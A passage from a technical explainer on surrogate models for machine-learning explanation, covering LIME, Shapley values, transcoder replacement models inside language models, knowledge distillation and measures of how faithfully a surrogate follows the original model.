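| 140 | 22% | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 150 (the patient) | 24% | 1 | 1 |
| 160 | 26% | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 180 | 30% | 0.0001 | 0.37 |

The best line rises by 2.0 percentage points for every 10 units of pressure with the narrow kernel, but falls by 0.9 points with the wide one. Checking the fit would have revealed that the wide line accounts for only 7% of the weighted variation in the model's predictions, compared with 98% for the narrow line. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this measure of fit, and anyone who relies on LIME should insist on seeing it.

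When LIME works, it can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy score conceals. In one example, a classifier sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data.

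### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to a model's inputs under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from $v(S)$, the average prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known.

Suppose a model uses age and blood pressure, and its average prediction is 20%. For one patient, knowing only the age raises the prediction to 30%, knowing only the blood pressure raises it to 24%, and knowing both raises it to 50%.

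| Order in which the inputs become known | Credit to age | Credit to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then blood pressure | 10 | 20 |
| Blood pressure, then age | 26 | 4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 18 | 12 |

The two values, 18 for age and 12 for blood pressure, add up to 30 points, the difference between this patient's 50% and the average of 20%. On their own, age adds 10 points and blood pressure adds 4. The other 16 points arise only when both are present, and the method splits them equally. A reader who sees only the two values can't tell that more than half of the effect comes from the combination.

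For $M$ inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. The sum covers every set without input $i$. A model with 25 inputs has about 33.6 million possible sets, which is usually too many to evaluate.

Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets. It fits a linear model to $v(S)$, with one coefficient for each input, and gives a set of $s$ inputs the weight

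$$k(M,s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) expresses this as two constraints, that the constant must equal the average prediction and that the coefficients must add up to the difference between the prediction and that average. In the example, the regression has to find the two numbers closest to 10 and 4 that add up to 30. Adding 8 to each gives 18 and 12 again.

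This regression has the same form as LIME's, but with different weights. LIME favours copies that closely resemble the real case, while Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to sets that have nearly all the inputs and sets that have hardly any. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that this choice significantly affects how credit for non-linear effects is divided. Shapley values also match the original model's output exactly for the case they explain, but the constraint guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the linear model describes the original's behaviour nearby.

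### What happens to a missing input

Calculating $v(S)$ requires deciding what it means for an input to be unknown. The marginal approach replaces unknown inputs with values from other patients, regardless of what is known about this one. The conditional approach uses only values consistent with this patient's known inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent.

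The marginal and conditional approaches can credit different inputs, which matters in an audit. If a model uses age and ignores year of birth, but the record contains both, the marginal approach gives all the credit to age. The conditional approach gives each half, because knowing the year of birth reveals the age. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race should therefore prefer the marginal approach, since the conditional one can credit an input the model never reads. But the marginal approach may query the original model on impossible patients, such as an 80-year-old born in 1990, and in general nobody knows whether a model's outputs for such patients mean anything.

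Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional approach, but Kernel SHAP makes the calculation manageable by assuming independent inputs. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) corrects the method for dependent inputs, and *shapr* (2025) provides software for the conditional version.

### Why explanations change from run to run

LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random samples, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. Quadrupling the number of queries roughly halves this noise, but it does not correct errors caused by a badly chosen kernel width or by sampling patients who could not exist.

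Correlated inputs cause problems for LIME whichever way it samples. If it alters each input independently, it queries the original model on unrealistic cases. If it samples only realistic cases, the correlated inputs vary together and the regression can't separate their effects, so a small change in the sample can shift weight from one input to another.

Explanation methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose that authors use a ten-item checklist to state the assumptions behind an explanation. The checklist would help readers see why two explanations differ, but not decide which one to act on.

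*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists many of the remedies researchers have tried. One replaces random sampling with a fixed procedure based on clusters in the data. Others keep sampling until the explanation stabilizes, start from prior beliefs about the coefficients, or search for the best kernel width. A fixed procedure gives the same explanation every time, but that explanation can still be wrong, so both stability and fidelity have to be checked. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace LIME's linear model with a small decision tree that has gradual rather than abrupt splits. This improved fidelity on the datasets they tested, but it takes more computation, and a tree is harder to read than a short list of weights.

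The *shapr* software also addresses sampling noise by correcting the weight of each set of inputs for the chance that the sample would include it at least once.

In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe that many local surrogates fit the same case almost equally well. They generate hundreds of these surrogates and keep a handful. The procedure first picks the surrogate that comes within a set tolerance of the original model on the most cases, then the one that covers the most remaining cases, and so on. The resulting set covers at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of the same size. For many problems, five linear models were enough to imitate the original faithfully, so the set can also serve as a global surrogate. The method assigns each training case to the surrogate that fits it best. For a new patient, the user has to query the original model to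 find the best-fitting surrogate, or use the one assigned to a similar patient.

Even with these remedies, a linear explanation cannot show an interaction. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) reports that about 71% of the local explanations in its benchmark contained at least one interaction. That figure is probably too high, because the detection method also found interactions in models built without any.

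### Replacement models inside language models

Large language models are too complex for a tree or a linear model to describe as a whole, so researchers build surrogates for their internal parts. Each of a language model's many layers has an attention step, which moves information between words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms that information. A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes it as a wider layer in which few units are active at once. Researchers call these units features and can often work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

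*Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a replacement model built from cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. The surrogate's output at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

where $a^{l'}$ lists how active each feature is at layer $l'$, and $W^{l' \to l}$ converts that activity into a contribution to layer $l$. Researchers use the transcoder in four steps:

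1. Record the inputs and outputs of every MLP block while the model processes a large body of text.
2. Train the transcoder to reproduce the outputs with a limited number of active features.
3. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks and check how often the predicted next word stays the same.
4. To explain one prompt, fix the attention patterns at their original values and add an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. Then draw a graph of how the features and error terms affect the output.

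Without the error terms, the replacement often matches the original model poorly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a full replacement gives the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with it 98.7% of the time. However, that test used a few dozen prompts for each stage of one narrow task, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text.

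The replacement reproduces the original exactly on the prompt in question, but only because the error terms absorb everything the transcoder misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The replacement score is more informative because it measures the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit to routes that do pass through one.

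*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers. Earlier transcoders often allowed the same number of active features in every layer, although the middle layers are much harder to imitate. The new method allows 360 active features for each word or word fragment and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. The transcoder still left 27.1% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6% for an equal allocation and 32.2% for the most common older method. It also scored higher on replacement and completeness than the alternatives. For two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8, so about a fifth of the influence still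 passed through error terms.

A transcoder can also go out of date. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact stored in a language model and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only 0.06 because the error terms accounted for what the transcoder missed. Scores on prompts about other facts hardly moved. A general test after an update, or a check of completeness alone, could therefore miss the damage. Further training on general text did not restore the score.

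A surrogate can match a layer's output more closely yet imitate the whole model less well. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active units of the original MLP and applied a simple linear correction. This reproduced the MLP's outputs less closely than transcoders did, but kept the model's final predictions closer to the original's. They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. Features that reappeared in the second run accounted for only about 30% of all feature activity in the smallest transcoders and 14% in the largest. Most of these recurring features closely matched individual units of the original. An explanation built on a feature that did not recur may describe an accident of training, and relying on a single LIME run carries a similar risk. Transcoders did better with specific concepts such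 as two-word phrases, which single units almost never represented cleanly.

Rudin's objection that two models can agree without working the same way also applies here. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a small artificial network whose workings were known. The network reached its answer through several successive steps, but the transcoder could replace these with a sum of single-step shortcuts that gave the same answer. Transcoders are usually trained to keep few features active, which encouraged this because a shortcut can need fewer features. Evidence that this also happens in real language models is still preliminary.

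### Choosing a surrogate

| Surrogate | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with new queries in each branch | Shows which groups the original treats differently, even when records are few | Individual thresholds change between runs |
| Rule list taken from the original's own trees | Uses conditions that the original contains | Needs access to those trees, and the order of the rules is hard to follow |
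| Additive model | One graph for each input, and it can be fitted to past scores without any queries | Hides interactions |
| Additive model with pairs | Recovers some of what interactions contribute | Many more graphs to read |
| LIME | A short explanation of one prediction, with a measure of how well it fits | Depends on the kernel width and the random sample |
| Shapley values, marginal | Add up to the prediction and give no credit to inputs the original ignores | May query the original on impossible cases |
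| Shapley values, conditional | Keep to realistic cases | Can credit inputs the original ignores |
| Small set of local models | A few linear models can cover most cases | A new case needs a rule for choosing among them |
| Transcoder replacement model | Traces steps inside a language model | Error terms carry part of the influence, and many features change between training runs |

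## Distilling a large network into a smaller one

A student network has to be small or fast enough for its job, but it doesn't have to be readable. The builder trains it much like any other neural network, except that it learns from the teacher's outputs as well as, or instead of, the correct answers.

### The distillation loss

A neural network that sorts cases into classes first computes a score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

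$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a network reads a scan and produces these logits:

| Class | Logit | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyst | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Abscess | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Tumour | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

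If a scan shows a cyst, the correct label gives the student only that diagnosis. The teacher's probabilities also show that the scan looks more like an abscess than a tumour, and learning such similarities helps the student with new cases. At temperature 1, the smaller probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2, these probabilities may be reversed. Raising the temperature makes them large enough for the student to learn from the differences.

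The usual loss combines the correct labels with the softened outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\, p^{S}\big) \;+\; \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\text{soft}} \,\|\, p^{S}_{\text{soft}}\big)$$

The first term is small when the student's probabilities $p^S$ favour the correct label $y$. The second is small when the student's softened probabilities match the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the teacher gets. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the second term's weaker effect on training at higher temperatures. If the student has the logits for abscess and tumour the wrong way round, the second term, with $T^2$ included, corrects the abscess logit about ten times as strongly at temperature 4 as at temperature 1. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

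A very high temperature is not always best, because it makes the student match all the teacher's logits equally closely, including those for classes to which the teacher gives almost no probability. Those logits may be mostly noise. In Hinton's tests on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

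In one set of tests, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained on the labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's softened outputs, it made 74. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels. The smaller one never saw those images, but it gained some of the benefit through the large network's outputs. In speech recognition, pooling ten networks raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single network trained to match their combined outputs reached 60.8%.

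Students can be far smaller than this. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained students for a particle physics task, recognising which jets (sprays of particles) come from top quarks. They distilled six teachers into five kinds of student with about 200,000 parameters each. All 30 students ranked jets better than the same networks trained without a teacher. Another student, with 2,000 parameters, matched a conventionally trained model with 2.1 million.

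### Methods for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Developers distill language models in three main ways.

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to reproduce them by minimising $-\log P_S(y_T \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_T$ is the teacher's answer. This needs only text, so it works even if the teacher's owner keeps the model's probabilities secret. However, the text shows only which tokens the teacher produced, not which others were nearly as likely, so the student lacks the information that softened outputs provide.

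A builder can also train the student on the teacher's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models from traces written by its larger R1 model. The trace shows the student how to reach an answer, but the student may get answers right without following the teacher's reasoning. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest student's mathematics by 10.4% and the largest's by only 0.2%. Students that scored well did not always reproduce the teacher's steps. The measure counted shared wording, so a sound argument in different words would have scored lower. Still, a correct final answer is weak evidence that a student reasons as its teacher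 does. Distilled models can also pick up reasoning errors, overconfidence and changed safety behaviour.

Both methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student has to continue its own text. After an early mistake, it may be in a position that no training example covered. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch:

1. Give the student a prompt and let it write an answer.
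2. Run the teacher on the same text to find the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
3. Score each token by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. Adjust the student to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, then repeat with new answers.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.5. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for many tokens at each step, which takes more memory but gives the student more information. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so a service that returns only text can't act as the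 teacher.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Its value depends on which distribution comes first:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v P_S(v)\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

$P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $v$ runs over the possible outputs. Hinton's loss uses the forward version, and on-policy distillation usually uses the reverse. Both versions are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the student can't match it.

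Suppose a question has two good answers, but mixing them produces a bad one. The teacher nearly always gives one of the good answers. The student is too small to copy this pattern, so it can only spread its probability evenly or concentrate it on one answer.

| | Good answer A | Bad mixture | Good answer B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| Spread-out student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
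| Concentrated student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out student, because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to any answer the teacher often gives. That student gives the bad answer a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the concentrated student, because it penalises giving answers the teacher rarely gives. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls this behaviour mode-seeking. The concentrated student rarely gives the bad answer, but it also almost never gives one of the good ones. If A and B were two possible diagnoses, a doctor using this student would not learn that the teacher gave them equal probability.

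### Whether the student copies the teacher

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues tested how closely students match their teachers. They left the correct labels out of the loss, so the student learned only from the teacher, and measured how often the two chose the same class for new images.

Distillation worked as expected in an easy case, where a small network learned to read handwritten digits from a teacher with the same architecture and agreed with it on over 99% of test images. A harder case used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and a larger network called ResNet-56. The student agreed with its teacher on less than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to its training data. The student's size can't explain this, because both networks had the same architecture. When the teacher was a group of five ResNet-56 networks, the best agreement was 86%.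 Students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with the group nearly as well. Much of the agreement therefore came from the networks being competent at the same task.

A shortage of data was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because more images and more varied ones raised agreement only a little. The researchers tried cropping, rotating and blending the images. The best of these methods reached the 86%, but simple crops and flips at temperature 4 already gave 84.5%. Using images that the teacher had never trained on also raised agreement slightly, but it lowered the student's accuracy.

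The evidence was stronger for the other explanation, that training failed to find a good solution. With the 50,000 synthetic images, the student agreed with the teacher on only 95% of the images it had trained on. When the researchers rotated, flipped and recoloured the images, that figure fell to 60%. Training a smaller network, ResNet-20, for a very long time did not close the gap, and changing the training algorithm made agreement worse. The student came close to full agreement only when its starting weights were at least about 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights. Starting 25% of the way there still produced a poor match.

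On-policy distillation of language models shows a similar pattern. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of teacher on coding and mathematics: models larger than the student, and copies of the student that had improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

| Teacher | Largest fall in the distillation loss | Share of the accuracy gap closed |
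|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 30% to 65% | 13% to 47.5% |
| Improved copy of the student | 96% to 99.5% | 71% to 77% |

As in Stanton's experiment, the student ended up close to its teacher only when it started close. With larger teachers, the training signal weakened while much of the disagreement between student and teacher remained, and Zhao and colleagues did not establish why. Li's group had recommended first training the student on answers written by the teacher. In the two cases where Zhao's group then used on-policy distillation, final accuracy was no better than without it.

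Builders can't choose a teacher by its test scores alone, because a teacher that scores higher than its student can still make the student worse. Li and colleagues distilled a larger model with slightly higher scores into a student that had improved through reinforcement learning. The student's scores fell to about where they had been before the reinforcement learning. Using an earlier version of the student as the teacher had almost the same effect.

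Students can also learn from a teacher that fails the training problems. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, chose 7,000 mathematics problems that each teacher had got wrong in a single attempt. One student's average score on other problems rose from 13.0% to 26.7% when it trained on these, and to 26.4% when it trained on problems the teachers had solved. The teachers might have solved some of the failed problems on a second attempt, but the near-equal gains suggest that the student learned general habits of reasoning, such as when to consider alternatives, rather than particular answers.

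### Comparing students with controls

A student may improve for reasons that aren't specific to its teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 models to separate the possible causes, using two kinds of control. One started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only on the correct labels, in a different order. The other used the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's outputs with uniform targets, which give every class the same probability. These targets contain no knowledge of the task, but they discourage overconfidence, which can improve accuracy by itself.

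The researchers counted knowledge as transferred only if students were significantly more similar to the teacher than both controls were on most similarity measures. The table gives results for one teacher per task, with the best setting for each method. Students had the same architecture as their teachers except on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Task | Accuracy: labels only | Accuracy: uniform targets | Accuracy: real teacher | Disagreement with teacher: labels only | Disagreement with teacher: distilled |
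|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 60.5% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet with altered images | 64.0% | 65.7% | 64.4% | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Spoken commands | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Predicting letters in Shakespeare | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 68.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 26.4% | 23.5% |

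In the first two rows, distillation made students barely more like their teachers. Uniform targets gave the best accuracy in four of the six rows, so those students did not need a real teacher to improve. The real teacher did help on Shakespeare and ImageNet. In jet tagging, the benefit grew with the strength of the teacher. The strongest teacher improved its students' rejection of false signals by 40% on average, and the weakest by 9%. This is hard to explain by uniform targets alone, because they would be the same whichever teacher they replaced.

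When students did become more like their teachers, the change was largest on the teacher's errors. On Shakespeare, agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions rose by up to 10 percentage points, and agreement with its right ones by just over 2. The loss itself helps to explain this. At temperature 1, it is smallest when the student's probability for each class equals

$$(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p^{T}$$

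where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong diagnosis 60% and the right one 40%. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the student's target is 54% for the wrong diagnosis and 46% for the right one, so it learns the error. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 30% and 70%, and the correct label outweighs the teacher.

The same formula explains why some teachers passed so little on to their students. The first TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its outputs gave the student almost no information beyond the labels. The teacher trained on altered images classified only 84% of them correctly. Its students became much more similar to it, and their agreement with its wrong answers rose by about 12 points.

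A student can also learn a planted error from its teacher. The researchers trained a teacher on a version of Shakespeare in which "tha" replaced every "the". In a later test, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times. A student trained with $\alpha = 0.9$ wrote it 436 times, compared with 106 for a control that had not learned from this teacher. In the ordinary Shakespeare experiments, raising the temperature reduced the copying of errors but also lowered accuracy.

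The language models in this study were tiny and predicted single letters, and the ImageNet test used only one teacher, so the results don't show how much a large medical language model would pass on to a student. The results are still evidence that a builder should train both controls before crediting an improvement to the teacher.

### Deviations that improve accuracy

A student may predict better because it differs from its teacher. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the two models' confidence case by case in more than 20 settings. Most of the deviations followed a pattern. The student often had even lower confidence than the teacher where the teacher's confidence was low, and in many language tasks it also had higher confidence where the teacher's was high.

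They attribute this to neural networks' tendency to learn strong patterns in the data before weak ones. In a simple linear model, a teacher that trains for time $t$ learns a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern with strength $\lambda$. A student that trains on the teacher's outputs for the same time learns that fraction of what the teacher learned, or $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})^2$ of the original pattern. If the teacher has learned 99% of a strong pattern and 39% of a weak one, the student learns about 98% and 15%. This is useful when the weak patterns are noise. After the researchers gave some CIFAR-100 training images the wrong labels, the student was even less confident about those images than its teacher, which had the same architecture, and its accuracy was 3% higher.

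A student's tendency to lose weak patterns does harm when those patterns are real. On ImageNet, where one teacher was right about only 78% of its training images, distillation made a student with the same architecture less accurate. In a controlled test on CIFAR-100, distillation helped the student when the teacher had fully learned its training data and harmed it when the teacher had learned only half. Switching to the correct labels partway through training helped only in the second case. In medicine, a weak pattern might be a mislabelled scan or a rare disease, and the student's overall accuracy would not show which it had lost.

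Whether closer copying improves accuracy depends on the teacher. In Stanton's experiments, closer agreement lowered the accuracy of student networks that had the same architecture as a single teacher, but raised it slightly when the teacher was a group of three networks that was more accurate than any student. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, although none matched them perfectly. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant link between agreement and accuracy in language models solving mathematics problems.

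### When better predictions are enough

If a student model will replace its teacher and the builder can test it on real outcomes, it may only need to predict better than the teacher, not match it. For example, a hospital could test a student on patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. If the student makes fewer serious errors than the teacher, including in the groups of patients most at risk, the hospital has little reason to require the two to agree.

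Better average accuracy is not enough if the case for using the student depends on evidence about the teacher. Suppose a regulator approved a diagnostic network after a clinical trial, and its manufacturer wants to sell a student that agrees with it on 86% of scans. The trial did not test the student's answers on the other 14%. Matching the teacher's accuracy would not solve this. In the first TinyImageNet experiment, teacher and student were both right about 60.5% of the time but gave different answers for 15% of the images. The manufacturer would have to show that the student agrees closely with the teacher, or test the student itself.

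When Stanton's group distilled ensembles of networks, the student closest to its teacher was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated. A developer who chose the most accurate student could therefore have lost some of the calibration that made the teacher safe to use. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should not treat a retained test score as the default evidence that distillation has succeeded, and should report the losses that matter for the model's intended use.

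An explanation needs fidelity even when the student predicts better, because a student that corrects the original model's errors hides them from an auditor.

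## Measuring how closely a surrogate follows the original

To measure fidelity, a builder compares the surrogate's outputs with the original's on cases not used to fit the surrogate. The builder can compare them in several ways, and a surrogate that scores well on one measure can score poorly on another.

### Agreement rate

The simplest measure is the share of test cases on which the two models give the same answer:

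$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,\hat{y}_f(x_i) = \hat{y}_g(x_i)\,]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases, and $\hat{y}_f$ and $\hat{y}_g$ are the classes that the original and the surrogate consider most likely.

A high agreement rate means little when one answer is much more common than the other. If the original flags 3% of patients as high-risk, a surrogate that never flags anyone agrees with it 97% of the time. One remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each class, a measure listed in the evaluation catalogue of DFKI, a German AI research centre. The surrogate above would then score 100% on the patients the original doesn't flag and 0% on those it does.

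Two models also agree partly because both are right on many of the same cases, so Stanton and colleagues compared their students with students of a different teacher. They give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% model must agree with the 95% model on at least 70% of cases, while the 55% model can agree with it on at most 60%.

### Differences between scores

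The agreement rate also ignores confidence, as two invented patients show:

| | Original's risk | Surrogate's risk | Same answer at a 50% threshold | Squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 99% | 60% | Yes | 0.152 | 0.459 |
| Patient B | 51% | 49% | No | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

The models count as agreeing about patient A, although their risks are 39 points apart, and as disagreeing about patient B, where the difference is trivial. Measures that use the scores themselves avoid this problem. The most common is R-squared:

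$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the original's average output. A perfect match scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the original's average scores 0.

R-squared depends on how varied the test cases are. If the surrogate's risk estimates are typically 5 percentage points off and the original's have a standard deviation of 20 points, R-squared is 0.94. In a ward of similar patients, where the standard deviation is only 6 points, the same errors give an R-squared of 0.31. Some researchers instead report the squared correlation, which also depends on how varied the cases are and would give a perfect score of 1 to a surrogate that halved every risk.

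If the models output probabilities, a builder can average the KL divergence from the original to the surrogate over the test cases. This takes every class into account, including unlikely ones, so it can reveal that the surrogate gives almost no probability to a tumour where the original gives a small but important one. But KL divergence is hard to interpret, and the average becomes infinite if, in even one case, the surrogate gives zero probability to a class that has a probability above zero in the original. The squared difference between probabilities is easier to interpret and always finite.

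### Worst-case error

Averages can dilute a dangerous error. If a surrogate matches the original exactly on 9,999 patients and is 90 points off on one, its root-mean-square error is only 0.9 points. The worst-case error is the largest difference anywhere in a stated set of inputs $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} |f(x) - g(x)|$$

Testing a sample of inputs shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the largest difference found. An upper limit requires a proof that covers all the inputs, and engineers have produced such proofs for some small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance. The worst-case measure also doesn't reflect how often large errors occur. A single absurd input can determine its value, so the builder has to choose $\mathcal{D}$ with care.

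### Internal fidelity

Comparing outputs can't answer Rudin's objection that two models may agree without relying on the same facts. DFKI calls the match between their reasons internal fidelity. A typical measure takes the $k$ inputs that matter most to each model, according to a method such as SHAP, and averages the overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\,T_k(f, x_i) \cap T_k(g, x_i)\,|}{k}$$

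where $T_k(f, x_i)$ is the set of top inputs for the original on case $i$. If three of the top five inputs match, the overlap is 60%. Two models that each picked five of 25 inputs at random would still overlap by 20% on average. The measure ignores direction, so age could raise the risk in one model and lower it in the other without reducing the score. It also picks up any noise in the explanation method. An alternative is to compare the changes to a case that would reverse each model's answer.

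According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), different kinds of surrogate can be equally accurate while relying on completely different inputs. It recommends comparing how two models rank their inputs by SHAP value. Ideally, one of them would be the original simulator, but calculating its SHAP values takes many extra runs.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. They compared the answers of 11 models, including GPT-4o, and the reasons behind those answers, without fitting any model to another. Each model answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. To compare reasons, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72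 between their confidence levels but only 0.45 between the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 between the effects of deleting single words.

Much of the apparent agreement in confidence came from mixing questions whose answer was yes with questions whose answer was no. When the answer was yes, the correlation for confidence fell to 0.50, close to the 0.43 for sentence deletions. When it was no, the two correlations were 0.41 and 0.43. An auditor should therefore compare scores within each group before concluding that two models share answers but not reasons.

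Similar attention patterns, which show where in the text models draw information from, are poor evidence that two models rely on the same sentences. The models' attention patterns had a typical squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in how deletions affected another model (0.002).

### Matching the test to the use

Every average depends on which cases went into it. If a builder divides the inputs into regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$, the overall error is

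$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_k$$

where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of test cases in region $k$ and $D_k$ is the average error there. A region with no test cases has a weight of zero, so the surrogate could give any output there without affecting the result.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* describes an experiment in which local surrogates explained 50 predictions near a neural network's decision boundary. Random test points were scattered around each prediction, but only 4.3% of them fell close to it. The average squared difference in probability was 0.109 for those close points and 0.054 overall, equivalent to typical errors of 33 and 23 percentage points. The paper also compares each surrogate with a constant prediction $r$, using a skill score:

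$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

The average skill was 0.74 overall but only 0.26 close to the prediction, the region that mattered most for the explanation. There, the surrogate's error was about a quarter lower than that of a constant.

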